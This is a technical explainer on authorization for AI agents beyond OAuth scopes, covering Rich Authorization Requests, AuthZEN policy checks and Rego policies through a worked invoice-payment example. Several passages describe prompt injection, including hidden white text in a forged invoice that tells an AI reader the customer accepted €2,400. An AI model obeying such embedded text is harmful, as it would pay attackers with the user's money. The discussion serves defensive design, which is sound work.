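# Fine-grained and per-transaction authorization for AI agents beyond OAuth scopes

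## How OAuth grants access and what changes when the client is an agent

OAuth is an open standard that lets a person give software limited access to an online account without handing over the password. It deals with authorization (what someone may do), not authentication (who someone is). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, published OAuth 2.0 in October 2012. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) consolidates the security rules introduced since then into a successor, which the IETF's working group planned to submit for approval in December 2026.

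Developers now also use OAuth for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that choose and carry out actions for a user through tools and services. One problem is that the user consents to a class of actions before the agent has chosen a particular one. Engineers have therefore proposed fine-grained and per-transaction authorization, in which permissions specify the exact action, last for a single transaction, or require the user's approval when the agent needs them.

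### An ordinary OAuth flow

Before OAuth, a budgeting service that wanted a customer's bank transactions would ask for the customer's bank password, store it, and log in as the customer. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this practice. The service got far more access than it needed, and the customer couldn't limit what it could access or for how long. To revoke one service's access, the customer had to change the password, which cut off all the other services too. A break-in at the service also exposed the customer's password.

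OAuth defines four roles. The user, whom the standard calls the resource owner, owns the account. The client, here the budgeting service, is the software that requests access. The resource server, here the bank's transaction system, holds the data or performs the action. The authorization server asks for the user's consent and issues the credentials. The bank may run it on the same machine as the resource server or elsewhere.

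The usual sequence of messages is the authorization-code flow:

1. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server. The link carries the client's identifier, a return address, and the scope that the client wants. A scope is a text label, such as `transactions:read`, that names a class of permitted operations. The link also carries a hash (a one-way fingerprint) of a random secret that the client has just generated.
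2. The authorization server logs the user in and shows a consent screen, a page that typically names the client and lists the permissions it wants. The user approves or refuses. The client never handles the password.
3. After approval, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code, a single-use string that should expire within ten minutes.
4. The client sends this code straight to the authorization server, together with the random secret. The server hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from the original link, so a thief who copied the code out of the browser cannot redeem it.
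5. The authorization server returns an access token, the credential that the client will present with each request, and often a refresh token.
6. The client requests the transactions and attaches the access token. The resource server checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and sufficient for the request, then returns the data.

OAuth does not define any scope values. Each authorization server defines its own or uses values from an extension. A client can request several scopes at once, and each one adds to the access requested. The server may grant less than the client requested, but it must then tell the client what it granted.

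Access tokens are short-lived to limit the damage if one leaks; the one in Hardt's sample response expires after 3,600 seconds, or one hour. The client can then get a new access token, with the same scope or a narrower one, by presenting a refresh token to the authorization server, never to the resource server. The user doesn't have to log in again or take any other part. The authorization server decides how long a refresh token lasts. Hardt and colleagues mention one policy that keeps extending its life as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days, so a single click on a consent screen can stay in force for years.

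The usual access token is also a bearer token, which means that anyone who holds it can use it, as with a banknote. It may be nothing more than a random string that the resource server looks up with the authorization server. Alternatively the token carries the permission inside itself, and the common format for that is the JSON Web Token (JWT), a set of named fields with a digital signature attached. The fields of a simplified one might read:

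```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://api.bank.example",
  "client_id": "budget-app",
  "scope": "transactions:read",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

In order, these are the issuer, the user, the resource server that should accept the token, the client, the scope, and the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The resource server verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, and the check fails if any field has been changed. The signature does not protect against theft, because a stolen JWT is still valid.

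### What the user's consent rests on

An OAuth consent screen lists the permissions a client requests, but not what the client will do with them. For most of OAuth's history it hardly needed to, because a developer had already written the program and it did much the same thing for every user. A budgeting service, for example, fetched a customer's transactions, sorted them and drew charts. A customer who approved `transactions:read` was in effect approving that program.

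The standard never states this assumption as a condition. Its definition of a client covers any application that makes requests with the user's authorization, however it chooses them. The assumption was never entirely safe, because a developer can ship an update after the user has consented, and an intruder can take over the service. Still, the developer can test an update before releasing it, and can look for and repair a breach.

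The authorization server evaluates its policies only when it creates a new access token. Hardt and colleagues count this as a simplification, because the resource server can then validate the token without working out again what the client may do. This matters little for a fixed program, whose behaviour an hour later is the behaviour the server reviewed when it issued the token, but an agent may not have chosen its action by then.

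### What an agent changes

The OAuth messages can stay the same when the client is an agent. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a desktop assistant whose user wants a board presentation from the company file store. The assistant's first request carries no token, so the file store refuses it and points the assistant to the authorization server it trusts. The assistant opens a browser, the user consents, and the assistant exchanges the authorization code for a token and fetches the file. This flow is the same as the budgeting service's, apart from the extra steps for finding the right server and identifying the client to it.

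An agent differs from a conventional client in what happens after the user consents. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user, Alice, who asks her assistant on a Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. The assistant checks her calendar and the weather forecast and starts comparing parks. On Tuesday afternoon, once a spot has been chosen, it turns out that the assistant needs permission to make a booking. No developer had written that booking into the program, and a consent screen on Monday could not have described it.

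By Tuesday Alice is also no longer watching the agent. Agents' tasks can run unsupervised for hours or days, and refresh tokens make this technically easy. The budgeting service also works in the user's absence when it fetches transactions overnight, but that absence matters more when the software is still choosing what to do. Dissanayaka describes the problem as consent that goes stale, because OAuth captures it once and the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured.

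The picnic example also involves a calendar, a weather service, a map and a booking system. Each may have its own authorization server, and none of these services receives the instruction that connects the requests. Often they cannot detect that an agent is calling, because OAuth has no standard field to mark a request as automated. In another of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, a research assistant downloads hundreds of papers through its user's subscription, and the database locks the account for suspected scraping. The draft argues from eleven such scenarios and offers no incident data, so it is better evidence of gaps in the standard than of how often those gaps cause harm.

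Two protocols carry much of the traffic between agents and the outside world. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting applications built on language models to outside tools and data. Authorization is optional in MCP, but when a deployment uses it, the MCP server acts as the OAuth resource server and the MCP client as the OAuth client, as specified in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, standardises how agents discover one another and delegate tasks, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). An agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, but the agent delegating a task to it cannot see its tools, memory or plan, as Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0*.

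Agents are no longer a marginal kind of client. MCP's maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in their July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though download counts don't show how many deployments use OAuth.

An agent also reads text that strangers wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email, web page or document redirect what the agent does. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of the email as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from data. The attacker doesn't need to steal a token, because the agent acts with its own. Security engineers have long called a program that is tricked into misusing its legitimate authority a "confused deputy", and Chen and colleagues warn of this problem where agents delegate work to one another.

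### The Alder Plumbing invoice

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the invoice from Alder Plumbing if it matches the €240 quote. In the simplest arrangement, the user connected a mailbox and a bank account some weeks ago, and the agent holds an access token for each. The mail provider's authorization server issued one with the scope `mail:read`, and the bank's issued the other with `payments:write`. The agent searches the mailbox, finds the invoice and the earlier quote, compares them, and sends the bank a payment order with a payee, an account number and an amount. The user is not looking at a screen when the agent sends the order.

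A genuine invoice is for €240 and gives Alder's own account number. An attacker could keep the amount but replace the account number with their own. The agent's comparison would still succeed, because the amounts match and the quote never gave an account number. This attack needs no prompt injection, only a false account number where the agent expects a real one. The attacker could also change the amount to €2,400 and add white text on a white background, telling any AI system reading the document that the customer has already accepted a revised quote. A less careful agent might believe this and pay.

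The bank's token is equally valid in all three cases. The user's condition, that the invoice should match the quote, exists only in the user's exchange with the agent. The mail provider stores both documents but plays no part in the payment. The bank receives the payment details but not the quote or the user's instruction.

Anyone who designs or judges this agent's authorization has to answer a series of questions:

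1. Is a scope like `payments:write` good enough for this task, or does the permission have to be narrower?
2. If it has to be narrower, how can the agent describe one payment, with its payee, account and amount, in a form that the authorization server and the bank can both process?
3. Suppose the agent starts with access to the mailbox alone. How does it ask for permission to pay once it has found the invoice?
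4. How does the request for approval reach a user who is on a train?
5. What ties the user's approval to €240 and Alder's account, or to a spending limit, so that the agent cannot use it for some other payment?
6. Inside the bank, the order passes through several systems before any money moves. How does each of them get a trustworthy record of what the user approved?
7. If the agent hands the comparison to a helper agent, how can it pass on access to two emails and nothing more?
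8. How long should the payment token work, and what stops a thief from using it in the meantime?
9. How many approval requests will the user read properly before starting to tap "yes" out of habit?
10. When a payment is within the permission but the invoice behind it is false, what could reveal that the user never meant to make it?
11. Would a system built on other principles handle all this better than more extensions to OAuth?
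12. Which of these mechanisms can a developer find today in MCP, A2A and commercial products?
13. How good is the evidence that any of them works, and which problems has nobody solved?

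## Judging whether scopes are enough for a task

The scope `payments:write` lets the agent make any payment from the account, but the task requires only one payment of €240 to Alder Plumbing. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between operators and operations. An operator is the function the agent calls, such as "transfer". An operation is the operator plus its operands, the values filled in for that call, as in "transfer €240 to Alder Plumbing". Scopes cover only operators, so however precise the user's instruction is, the bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers, and the user has to agree or abandon the task.

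Sharma and colleagues simulated an agent that called a permitted operator with altered operands, such as a different amount or recipient. Operator-level authorization allowed every such call. This result follows almost directly from the definition of a scope, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often real agents make such calls.

### Counting finer scopes

Sharma and colleagues argue that splitting the scope into narrower ones cannot work. A bank could offer `pay:alder:200-300:current`, for example, which would permit payments of €200 to €300 to Alder from the user's current account. But the combinations multiply, amounts vary continuously, and some values become known only while the task is running, they argue.

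If the user has 20 payees and 3 accounts, and the bank divides amounts into 10 bands, it needs 20 × 3 × 10 = 600 scopes. A second currency would double that. The agent could still pay €299 on a €240 invoice, because both amounts fall in the same band. If the bank instead defined scopes for every amount up to €1,000, to the cent, it would need 6 million.

Separate scopes for payees, bands and accounts would reduce the number to 33. But OAuth scopes add to one another, so `payee:alder` and `amount:200-300` together would allow any payment to Alder plus any payment in that band. The bank could define its scopes to restrict one another, but they still wouldn't record which amount goes with which payee, so an agent with permission to pay Alder €240 and the landlord €1,500 could also pay Alder €1,500.

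One weakness of the counting argument is that the bank does not have to list its scopes in advance. It could accept a label created for each payment, such as `pay:alder:240.00:current`, and would then need one rule for reading labels instead of 600 entries. If the bank also linked "alder" to an account number that the user had confirmed earlier, a payment to the attacker's account would fail. But such a label is a small data structure encoded as a string, and other banks would not share its format. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an OAuth extension, provides a structured format for this purpose.

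A scope label cannot contain a value that nobody has looked up yet. If a user tells an agent to pay the amount on a quote, the agent doesn't know that amount until it opens the quote. It could read the quote first and then request permission for €240, but by then the user may have left, and the bank still cannot check where the €240 came from. Sharma and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account and the amount depends on what Citi later reports. Their proposal, PAuth, has each server work out the permitted calls from the text of the user's task.

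### Four faults with different remedies

Breadth is only one of the complaints about scopes, and discussions often run four of them together:

| Fault | In the invoice task | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The scope is too broad | `payments:write` covers every payee and amount | A structured description of the payment, and an approval tied to it |
| The scope lasts too long | The agent can still make payments next month | Short-lived or single-use tokens, and revocation |
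| A general-purpose client cannot interpret the scope | The agent meets a bank whose scope is `pmt.init.2` | Published, machine-readable descriptions of permissions |
| Nobody knew at consent time what the task would need | The user connected only the mailbox, and an invoice turned up | A request for more permission during the task, with approval on the user's phone if necessary |

Fixing one fault can leave the others in place. An agent with a `payments:write` token that expires after one minute can still empty the account in that minute. Permission to pay Alder exactly €240 is narrow, but if it has no expiry date or use limit, the agent could pay the same bill every month.

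Interpreting scopes is a problem mainly for agents. A service's documentation defines what its scopes mean, and the developer of a conventional program reads it and writes the right scope string into the code. An agent that finds an unfamiliar tool while working may have only the string. Jia and Peng (2026) point out in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* that MCP has no standard way for a tool's description to list the scopes it requires. They propose an optional `security` field that would list them and could also link to the authorization server's details. The agent could then request the right scope, but it still couldn't tell from the string what else that scope permits.

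Jia and Peng want this field mainly so that an agent can collect all its permissions at once. The agent plans its workflow, looks up the scopes for each step, drops redundant ones, and asks for consent once per authorization server. In their example, an agent reads a document, updates it and creates calendar events. If `drive.write` already includes reading, the agent requests only `drive.write` and `calendar.write`. For the invoice, the user would still see two consent screens, because the mail provider and the bank have separate authorization servers.

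This method, called scope aggregation, reduces interruptions, but the agent holds more access for longer. Jia and Peng warn that the agent still has the permissions for the first step while it carries out the last, and that a user may approve a long list of permissions without understanding it. They recommend exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step, revoking it at the end, and grouping the permissions on the consent screen by step. Aggregation also requires a plan that doesn't change during the task. Alice's picnic assistant, for example, would have had to guess on Monday that it would need the booking permission.

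### Gaps that finer scopes would not close

Chen and colleagues analyse five consumer use cases, five business use cases and one security incident response. In their smart-home case, a user authorizes a home hub to brighten the bedroom lights, set the thermostat and start the coffee maker at 7 a.m. on weekdays. A scope such as `device:bedroom_light:brightness` can express one of these permissions precisely, but the owner of a home with hundreds of devices could have to approve thousands of scopes. The draft calls this "scope explosion". The scope also has no standard place for the condition "weekdays at 7 a.m.", so each manufacturer would have to build that check itself.

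Other cases involve limits on quantity. The research assistant that got its user locked out of a database should have had permission to download at most 100 papers an hour, which an ordinary scope cannot express. In another case, a user allows up to 100 units to be spent on a business trip, and a coordinating agent assigns the flight to one agent and the hotel to another. Each booking could be within the limit but their total could exceed it. Even an exact limit in each agent's token wouldn't prevent this, because the services would need a shared running total.

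The August 2026 version of the draft adds a problem it calls "silent execution within a valid grant". If an action falls inside a permission the user has already given, no new consent screen appears, even when the action is irreversible. The Alder agent is in this situation with its `payments:write` token. The bank has no reason to show a consent screen, so wording it better would not help.

The draft concludes with six major gaps in OAuth. OAuth collects permission up front and gives an agent no standard way to pause and ask the user a question. Its tokens cannot securely represent a chain of agents. It revokes tokens one at a time, authorizes clients individually rather than as a group, and produces no proof that the user approved a particular action. Finer scopes would not close any of these gaps, but they would limit the damage in the meantime. The draft warns that developers who cannot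 obtain permissions during a task are tempted to request broad, long-lived "god tokens" at the start.

### Letting the user decline part of a request

Users can remove some excess permissions at the consent screen if the service makes those scopes optional. Cloudflare, which runs network and hosting services for websites, introduced optional scopes in 2026. Before that, its users could only approve or refuse the whole request. In *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent*, Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez use MCP servers to show why optional scopes are needed. These servers may request broad permissions because an agent could in theory use them all, but most users would not want an agent to have that much access.

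Developers can now mark some of an application's scopes as optional, and the user can deselect those. In Cloudflare's example, an application requests two required scopes, for reading the user's details and changing the user's programs, and two optional ones, for writing to a data store and reading website settings. If the user declines an optional scope, the access token omits it, so the application must check which scopes it received.

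InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* notes that GitHub, Google and Microsoft already offered forms of partial consent. Cloudflare added a way for developers to decide which permissions users may decline. InfoQ suggests that agents should require read access, treat write access as optional, and stop cleanly if they lack a permission.

The effect depends on whether users decline optional scopes. The consent screen still grants the full request by default, and an application whose developer marks nothing as optional behaves as before. Vargas and colleagues report more than a million authorizations since June across all third-party applications, but not how many users declined anything. Users can also choose which accounts an application may reach, according to Cloudflare's *Improved OAuth experience for consent and management* (2026).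 At a bank, this choice would cut the 600 scopes by a factor of 3, to 200, but it would not let the user keep `payments:write` and cap it at €240.

Optional scopes do little when an agent needs a permission that nobody foresaw. Cloudflare (2026) announced in October that users of its MCP server can handle such cases by connecting with minimal permissions and approving more when the agent needs them.

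### Policy checks at the resource server

Defenders of scopes can reply that a scope is only an upper bound, so the resource server can still refuse a request that the token covers. For example, a bank can refuse a valid `payments:write` request because the account is empty or the payee looks suspicious. Many systems make such decisions with attribute-based rules, which consider properties of the user, the action, the resource and the circumstances. One rule could allow payments of up to €500 from the current account to payees on an approved list. It would replace hundreds of scopes, and the bank could change it without asking the user to consent again.

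The service that receives a request often leaves this decision to separate software, called a policy engine. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, standardise the messages between the two. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, approved the specification in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, according to OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). It comes from the foundation's AuthZEN working group, and engineers usually call the interface AuthZEN. For the Alder payment, the bank's payment service might send the policy engine this question:

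```json
{
  "subject": {"type": "user", "id": "user-4821"},
  "action": {
    "name": "make_payment",
    "properties": {
      "amount": "240.00",
      "currency": "EUR",
      "payee_account": "alder-001"
    }
  },
  "resource": {"type": "account", "id": "current"},
  "context": {"client": "invoice-agent", "first_payment_to_payee": false}
}
```

The policy engine answers with `"decision": true` or `"decision": false`. A refusal can include a reason or an instruction that the user must log in with a stronger method. Suitable rules would stop two of the attacks on the invoice. A €500 limit would block the €2,400 payment, and a rule against unconfirmed new payees would block payment to the attacker's account.

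*AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) extends the method to agents by translating an MCP tool call, including its parameters, into an AuthZEN request before the tool runs. In an example from the OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, an agent tries to look up a customer. The user's identity comes from the token, the action from the tool's name, and the customer number from the call. The profile makes detailed checks possible but does not require them. In *Updated COAZ proposal*, a message to the working group's mailing list, Atul points out that a policy engine may base its decision on the tool's name alone. Such a deployment again authorizes the operator without checking its parameters.

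Sharma and colleagues make a stronger reply, that a general policy can allow payments the user hasn't authorized. If an administrator has capped payments at $500 and the user says "pay $100", the policy would allow the agent to pay $499 even though it has no permission to do so. In the Alder case, a payment of €499 to Alder's genuine account would satisfy every rule above, because the bank wrote those rules for all its customers and their tasks, and none of them refers to today's quote. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat general policy and permission for a particular task as separate layers, and expect systems to need both.

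A designer could try to join the layers by adding the user's instruction to the `context` field, which accepts any data, but the instruction has to reach the bank in a form that the agent cannot alter. If the agent fills in the field, and hidden text in the invoice has led it to write that the user accepted €2,400, the policy engine will compare the payment with a false instruction and approve it.

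### A test for designers

A designer can start by considering the worst request that the token and the resource server's policy would allow, since a prompt injection could lead the agent to send it. Narrow scopes are enough if that request only reads harmless data, if the user can undo it, or if the possible loss is small.

Read-only access doesn't change an account, but it can expose its contents. A scope for reading a public timetable is clearly enough. `mail:read` covers password-reset messages as well as invoices, so it is enough only if the agent can't send what it reads to a stranger, or if the provider can restrict the scope to one folder.

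An action counts as reversible only if the user is likely to notice it and can restore the earlier state without the recipient's help. A calendar entry or a draft email qualifies. A bank transfer usually doesn't, because the recipient may already have withdrawn the money.

A task is low value only if the total possible loss is small, not just the loss from a single action. With a limit of €20 per payment, an agent that makes one payment a minute could still spend €1,200 in an hour. If the bank also allows only five such payments a day, the user can lose at most €100 a day. An ordinary scope cannot express either limit, so the bank has to enforce both.

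In the Alder task, a scope is therefore enough for access to a mail folder that holds only invoices and quotes. A scope is also enough to let the agent prepare a payment that the user must release in the banking app. `payments:write` meets none of the three criteria. To pay the invoice by itself, the agent needs a permission that names the payee, the account and the amount.

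## Describing the permitted action as structured data

The IETF published *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RAR), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, as RFC 9396 in May 2023. RAR adds a parameter called `authorization_details`, which an agent can use to specify a payee, an account and an amount. A client can send the parameter wherever it could send a scope. The parameter holds JSON, a text format that arranges data as named fields and values. Many of the RFC's examples come from banking, beginning with a transfer of 45 euros to a merchant.

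### The object for the Alder payment

The value of `authorization_details` is a list of objects, and each object describes one permission. To pay the plumbing invoice, the agent could send this list:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "locations": ["https://api.bank.example/payments"],
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "240.00"},
    "creditorName": "Alder Plumbing",
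    "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE02120300000000202051"},
    "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 1042"
  }
]
```

RAR itself requires only the `type` field. The type determines which other fields the object may contain and what they mean, and each authorization server controls its own types. RAR also offers five common fields that any service can reuse:

- `locations` gives the address of the resource server.
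- `actions` lists what the client may do there.
- `datatypes` lists the kinds of data it may reach.
- `identifier` picks out one resource, such as a particular account.
- `privileges` gives a level of access, such as `admin`.

The Alder object uses the first two. Its last four fields are specific to payments: the amount, the payee's name, the payee's account number, and the transfer reference.

An object covers every combination of the values in its common fields. If one object lists the actions `read` and `write` and the datatypes `contacts` and `photos`, the client gets all four combinations. A client that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects. Separate objects also keep each amount with its payee, which separate scopes for payees and amounts could not do.

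### From the agent's request to the bank

In the ordinary OAuth flow, the client puts the object into the link that opens the user's browser. Anyone who controls the browser can then read or alter the object, and a long object makes a very long link. If tampering is a concern, the client must protect the request by signing it or by sending it directly to the authorization server over an encrypted connection. The second method, called a pushed authorization request, leaves only a reference in the link. Neither method helps if the agent has already copied the attacker's account number from the invoice, because the client would then be protecting the wrong number.

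The authorization server checks the object against the definition of its type. It must reject an object with an unknown type, an unknown field, an invalid value or a missing required field. Rejecting unknown fields is useful because an unknown field could be a limit. If a client added `"validUntil": "2026-12-31"` and the server ignored it, the permission would last longer than the client requested.

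Next, the server asks the user for consent. RAR leaves the wording to each deployment, so the bank has to write a template for every type. A good one for the Alder object might read "Pay €240.00 to Alder Plumbing, account DE02 … 2051, from your current account". A server without a template might show only `payment_initiation` or the raw JSON, and few users could judge what they were approving. Even with a good template, the screen could show "Alder Plumbing" beside the attacker's account number, because the agent supplies the name. The bank should check that the name belongs to the account, or display the name it has on record.

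The user can approve less than the client requested, and the server can add information. The Alder object, for example, doesn't specify which account the money should come from, so the user could choose one on the consent screen and the bank could add it to the token. In another of Lodderstedt and colleagues' examples, a client requests a medical record without knowing its number, and the server fills in the number of the record that the user selects. The authorization server must return the granted details with the access token, although it may omit some values. The client should read these details before it acts.

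The authorization server must also make the details available to the resource server. If the access token is a JWT, the authorization server can include them as a signed field, which the bank's payment service reads without contacting another server. Otherwise, the payment service can look them up with the authorization server through token introspection. Introspection adds a message but keeps the token small and the payment details out of it.

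### Three payment orders

Suppose the user has approved the Alder object and the resulting token lasts an hour. The bank's payment service receives three orders with that token:

| Payment order | Comparison with the token | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| €240.00 to Alder's account | Every field matches | Pay |
| €2,400.00 to Alder's account | The amount differs | Refuse |
| €240.00 to Alder's account again, ten minutes after the first payment | Every field matches | Refuse |

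RAR gives the bank the approved values for the first two checks, but the bank has to write the code that compares them. RAR requires strings to be compared exactly, without normalising them, so "240" and "240.00" do not match. The type definition should specify one format for amounts, or the bank may refuse a correct payment.

The third check is entirely up to the implementer, because RFC 9396 defines no limit on how many times a client may use a permission. An agent that repeated the order by mistake could pay Alder several times within the hour, and each order would match the token. To prevent this, the bank has to record the first payment and look for that record before making another.

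The bank should record each payment under the user's approval rather than the access token's identifier, because a client with a refresh token may be able to get a second access token with the same details. The bank would miss a repeat payment if it checked only the first token's identifier. Lodderstedt and colleagues' sample token contains a transaction identifier, `txn`, for tracing a payment through the bank's systems. A bank could also use `txn` to enforce single use if every token from the same approval carried the same value. The bank must check and update the record in one step, or two simultaneous orders could both succeed.

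Cancelling the token after one request would be too restrictive, because if the connection drops, the agent may need the token to find out whether the bank has paid. The RFC's sample payment permits `initiate`, `status` and `cancel`, and only `initiate` needs a single-use limit. The bank could also recognise a repeated order and return the result of the first one, so that a retry doesn't cause a second payment.

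None of these checks would catch a false invoice. If the agent put the attacker's account number in the object and the user approved it, the payment order would match the object exactly. RAR can protect the payment from changes after approval, but, as *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* (2026) points out, it doesn't include the task needed to judge whether the payment is appropriate.

### How an agent learns an unfamiliar type

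An agent that encounters an unfamiliar bank can have as much trouble with RAR types as with scope names. RFC 9396 lets an authorization server publish the names of the types it supports, but defines no way for a client to find out which fields they contain. If the agent guesses, the server will reject an object with a wrong or missing field, and it returns the same error code, `invalid_authorization_details`, for every kind of mistake.

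Even when two documents use the same type name, their fields can differ. Lodderstedt and colleagues use the type `payment_initiation` in their examples, and so does Zehavi (2026) in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation*, but the amount field is `instructedAmount` in the first document and `instructed_amount` in the second. A bank that followed Zehavi's version would reject the Alder object above.

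Zehavi, who works at Raiffeisen Bank International, wrote this draft to help clients discover types and recover from refusals. The IETF's OAuth working group has adopted it, and the latest version dates from 23 August 2026. The draft lets an authorization server publish a schema for each type, a machine-readable description of the fields an object may contain. The sample schema for payments requires an amount and an account number, restricts currencies to three capital letters, and limits the payment reference to 140 characters. An agent could use this schema to build a valid object for a bank it had never dealt with.

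Schemas can contain mistakes too. The draft requires each schema to accept only the type name that the server lists for it. Its sample for HelseID, Norway's login service for healthcare, lists a type as `helseid_authorization`, but the schema requires `helseid_autorization`, without the "h". An agent that followed the schema would send a type that the server doesn't list. The payment schema accepts "240", "240.0" and "240.00" as amounts, which RAR's rule for comparing strings treats as three different values.

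The draft's other main proposal spares the agent from building the object at all. For the Alder payment, it would work as follows:

1. The agent sends the bank an order for €240, using a token that doesn't permit the payment.
2. The bank's payment service refuses with HTTP status 401 and the error code `insufficient_authorization`.
3. The refusal includes a ready-made `authorization_details` object, which the service has built from the failed order.
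4. The agent sends that object to the authorization server, and the user approves the payment.
5. The agent receives a new token and repeats the order.

Early versions of the draft called the error `insufficient_authorization_details` and used status 403, so developers may still see both. In the mailing-list exchange *Request for review of draft-zehavi-oauth-rar-metadata* (2026), Zehavi explains that a bank has many clients for each resource server, and that the ready-made object saves those clients from learning how to construct one. Another proposal, the transaction authorization challenge, also uses RAR.

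The ready-made object will have the right format, but its contents come from the agent's order. If that order contains the attacker's account number, so will the object. The refusal is also unsigned, as Zehavi notes in the slides for *RAR Metadata & Error Remediation*, so the authorization server can't use it to verify that the bank's payment service wrote the object or that the agent didn't change it. The authorization server therefore has to validate the object like any other request and show its contents to the user.

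The refusal can also include a reference, a short string that stands for the required permission. If the agent already holds a token obtained under the same reference, it can try that token before asking the user again. The resource server must omit the reference for single-use tokens, but a missing reference doesn't prove that a token is single-use, because the draft only recommends references for reusable ones. The bank still needs its own record of payments. To prevent endless loops, the draft recommends that the client give up after one attempt with a stored token and one with a new token.

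Zehavi also recommends leaving large or sensitive details out of JWTs and providing them through introspection. Judith Kahrer, who reviewed an earlier version, objected that services don't usually introspect JWTs, and suggested issuing random strings as tokens instead. Zehavi replied that a random string doesn't reveal which authorization server issued it, which is a problem for a service that accepts tokens from several.

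Raiffeisen uses ready-made objects in its banking services, according to Zehavi. HelseID and an MCP working group have shown interest in the schemas and the error code. MCP does not yet include RAR.

### Choices that can undo the detail

A designer has to decide how specific the object should be. If Alder needed an extra part and charged €244, a permission for exactly €240 would block the payment. A maximum of €250 would let it through, but would also let a dishonest supplier add €10 to the invoice. The exact amount is better for this task because the user asked for payment only if the invoice matched the quote. A maximum suits a task such as booking a hotel, where the price may change between approval and payment. Requiring an exact match can also block a payment over a harmless difference. If the bank insisted on the reference "Invoice 1042", it would refuse a payment marked "Invoice no.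 1042".

Leaving out a field can broaden a permission, so a type's definition must state whether an object without an amount is invalid or permits any amount. In one of Lodderstedt and colleagues' examples, a client that already has the user's approval requests a token by giving only a type and a location. The request covers every payment permission the user has approved at that location.

Comparing the text of two authorization objects isn't enough to determine which is broader. One service may treat `write` as including `read`, while another keeps them separate. Permission to collect up to $100 should cover an $80 payment, although the amounts differ. RFC 9396 provides no general method for such comparisons, so the authorization server needs rules for each type of object.

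Combining the object with scopes can cancel the object's limits. A client may send both in one request, and the authorization server must show the user the merged result, but RAR doesn't specify how to combine them, so each service sets its own rule. Suppose the agent requests `payments:write` together with the Alder object. If the bank adds the permissions together, as OAuth does with scopes, the agent can still pay anyone any amount. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that each service use only one of the two forms. The Alder agent could follow this advice by requesting `mail:read` from the mail provider and a RAR object from the bank, if the bank stopped accepting `payments:write` for payments.

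OAuth 2.0 requires authorization servers to ignore request parameters they do not recognise, so a server without RAR support could discard the Alder object and issue a token with its default permissions. The client can detect this because the response will contain no `authorization_details`, and it should then stop. A resource server that receives the details but checks only the type is harder to detect. A developer can test for this by obtaining a token for €240 in the bank's test system and trying to pay €241.

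Somebody also has to define the types, and RFC 9396 creates no central register of them. It recommends that designers whose types will run on many servers name them with a web address they control, so that two organisations don't use the same name for different things. This doesn't give banks a shared format. According to IETF's *OAuth WG Meeting Minutes* (2026), a participant asked about a common schema when Zehavi presented the metadata draft in March 2026, and Zehavi answered that the topic had not come up for discussion. An agent may therefore be able to look up every bank's payment type but find a different one at each bank.

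### Sending a policy instead of fixed values

A type can express only the conditions that its designer foresaw. The smart-home hub, for example, needs a field for "weekdays at 7 a.m.", and the next device may need a different one. *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the client send a small policy inside `authorization_details` and that the resource server evaluate it against every action. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. An earlier proposal, *Cedar Profile for OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, did much the same with the policy language Cedar.

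Under Liu and colleagues' draft, the object has the type `rego_policy`. A policy for the Alder payment might read:

```rego
package agent

default allow = false

allow if {
  input.action == "initiate"
  input.currency == "EUR"
  input.amount <= 240
  input.creditor_iban == "DE02120300000000202051"
}
```

The bank's policy engine receives the payment order as `input` and allows it only if all four conditions hold. The authorization server can approve or reject the request without running the policy, using common fields such as `actions` and `locations`, which set an outer limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this check is approximate and leave the resource server responsible for keeping the agent within the approved permission.

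For the Alder payment, the common fields would show only that the agent wants to initiate payments at the bank. The €240 limit would be in the policy, which the agent wrote. If hidden text in the invoice led the agent to write `input.amount <= 2400`, the authorization server could approve the request without detecting the change, and a consent screen that displayed the code would help few users. An earlier version of the draft, from March 2026, suggests that authorization servers maintain policy templates. With a template, the bank would write the rule and its consent text, and the agent would supply only the amount and the account.

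Field names are another source of error, because the resource server determines what `input` contains. If the policy uses `input.creditor_iban` but the bank calls that field `creditorAccount`, the condition fails and the bank refuses the payment, which is inconvenient but safe. But in Rego, a negative condition such as `not input.first_payment_to_payee` is true if the field doesn't exist, so a bank that used another name for the field would allow payments to new payees.

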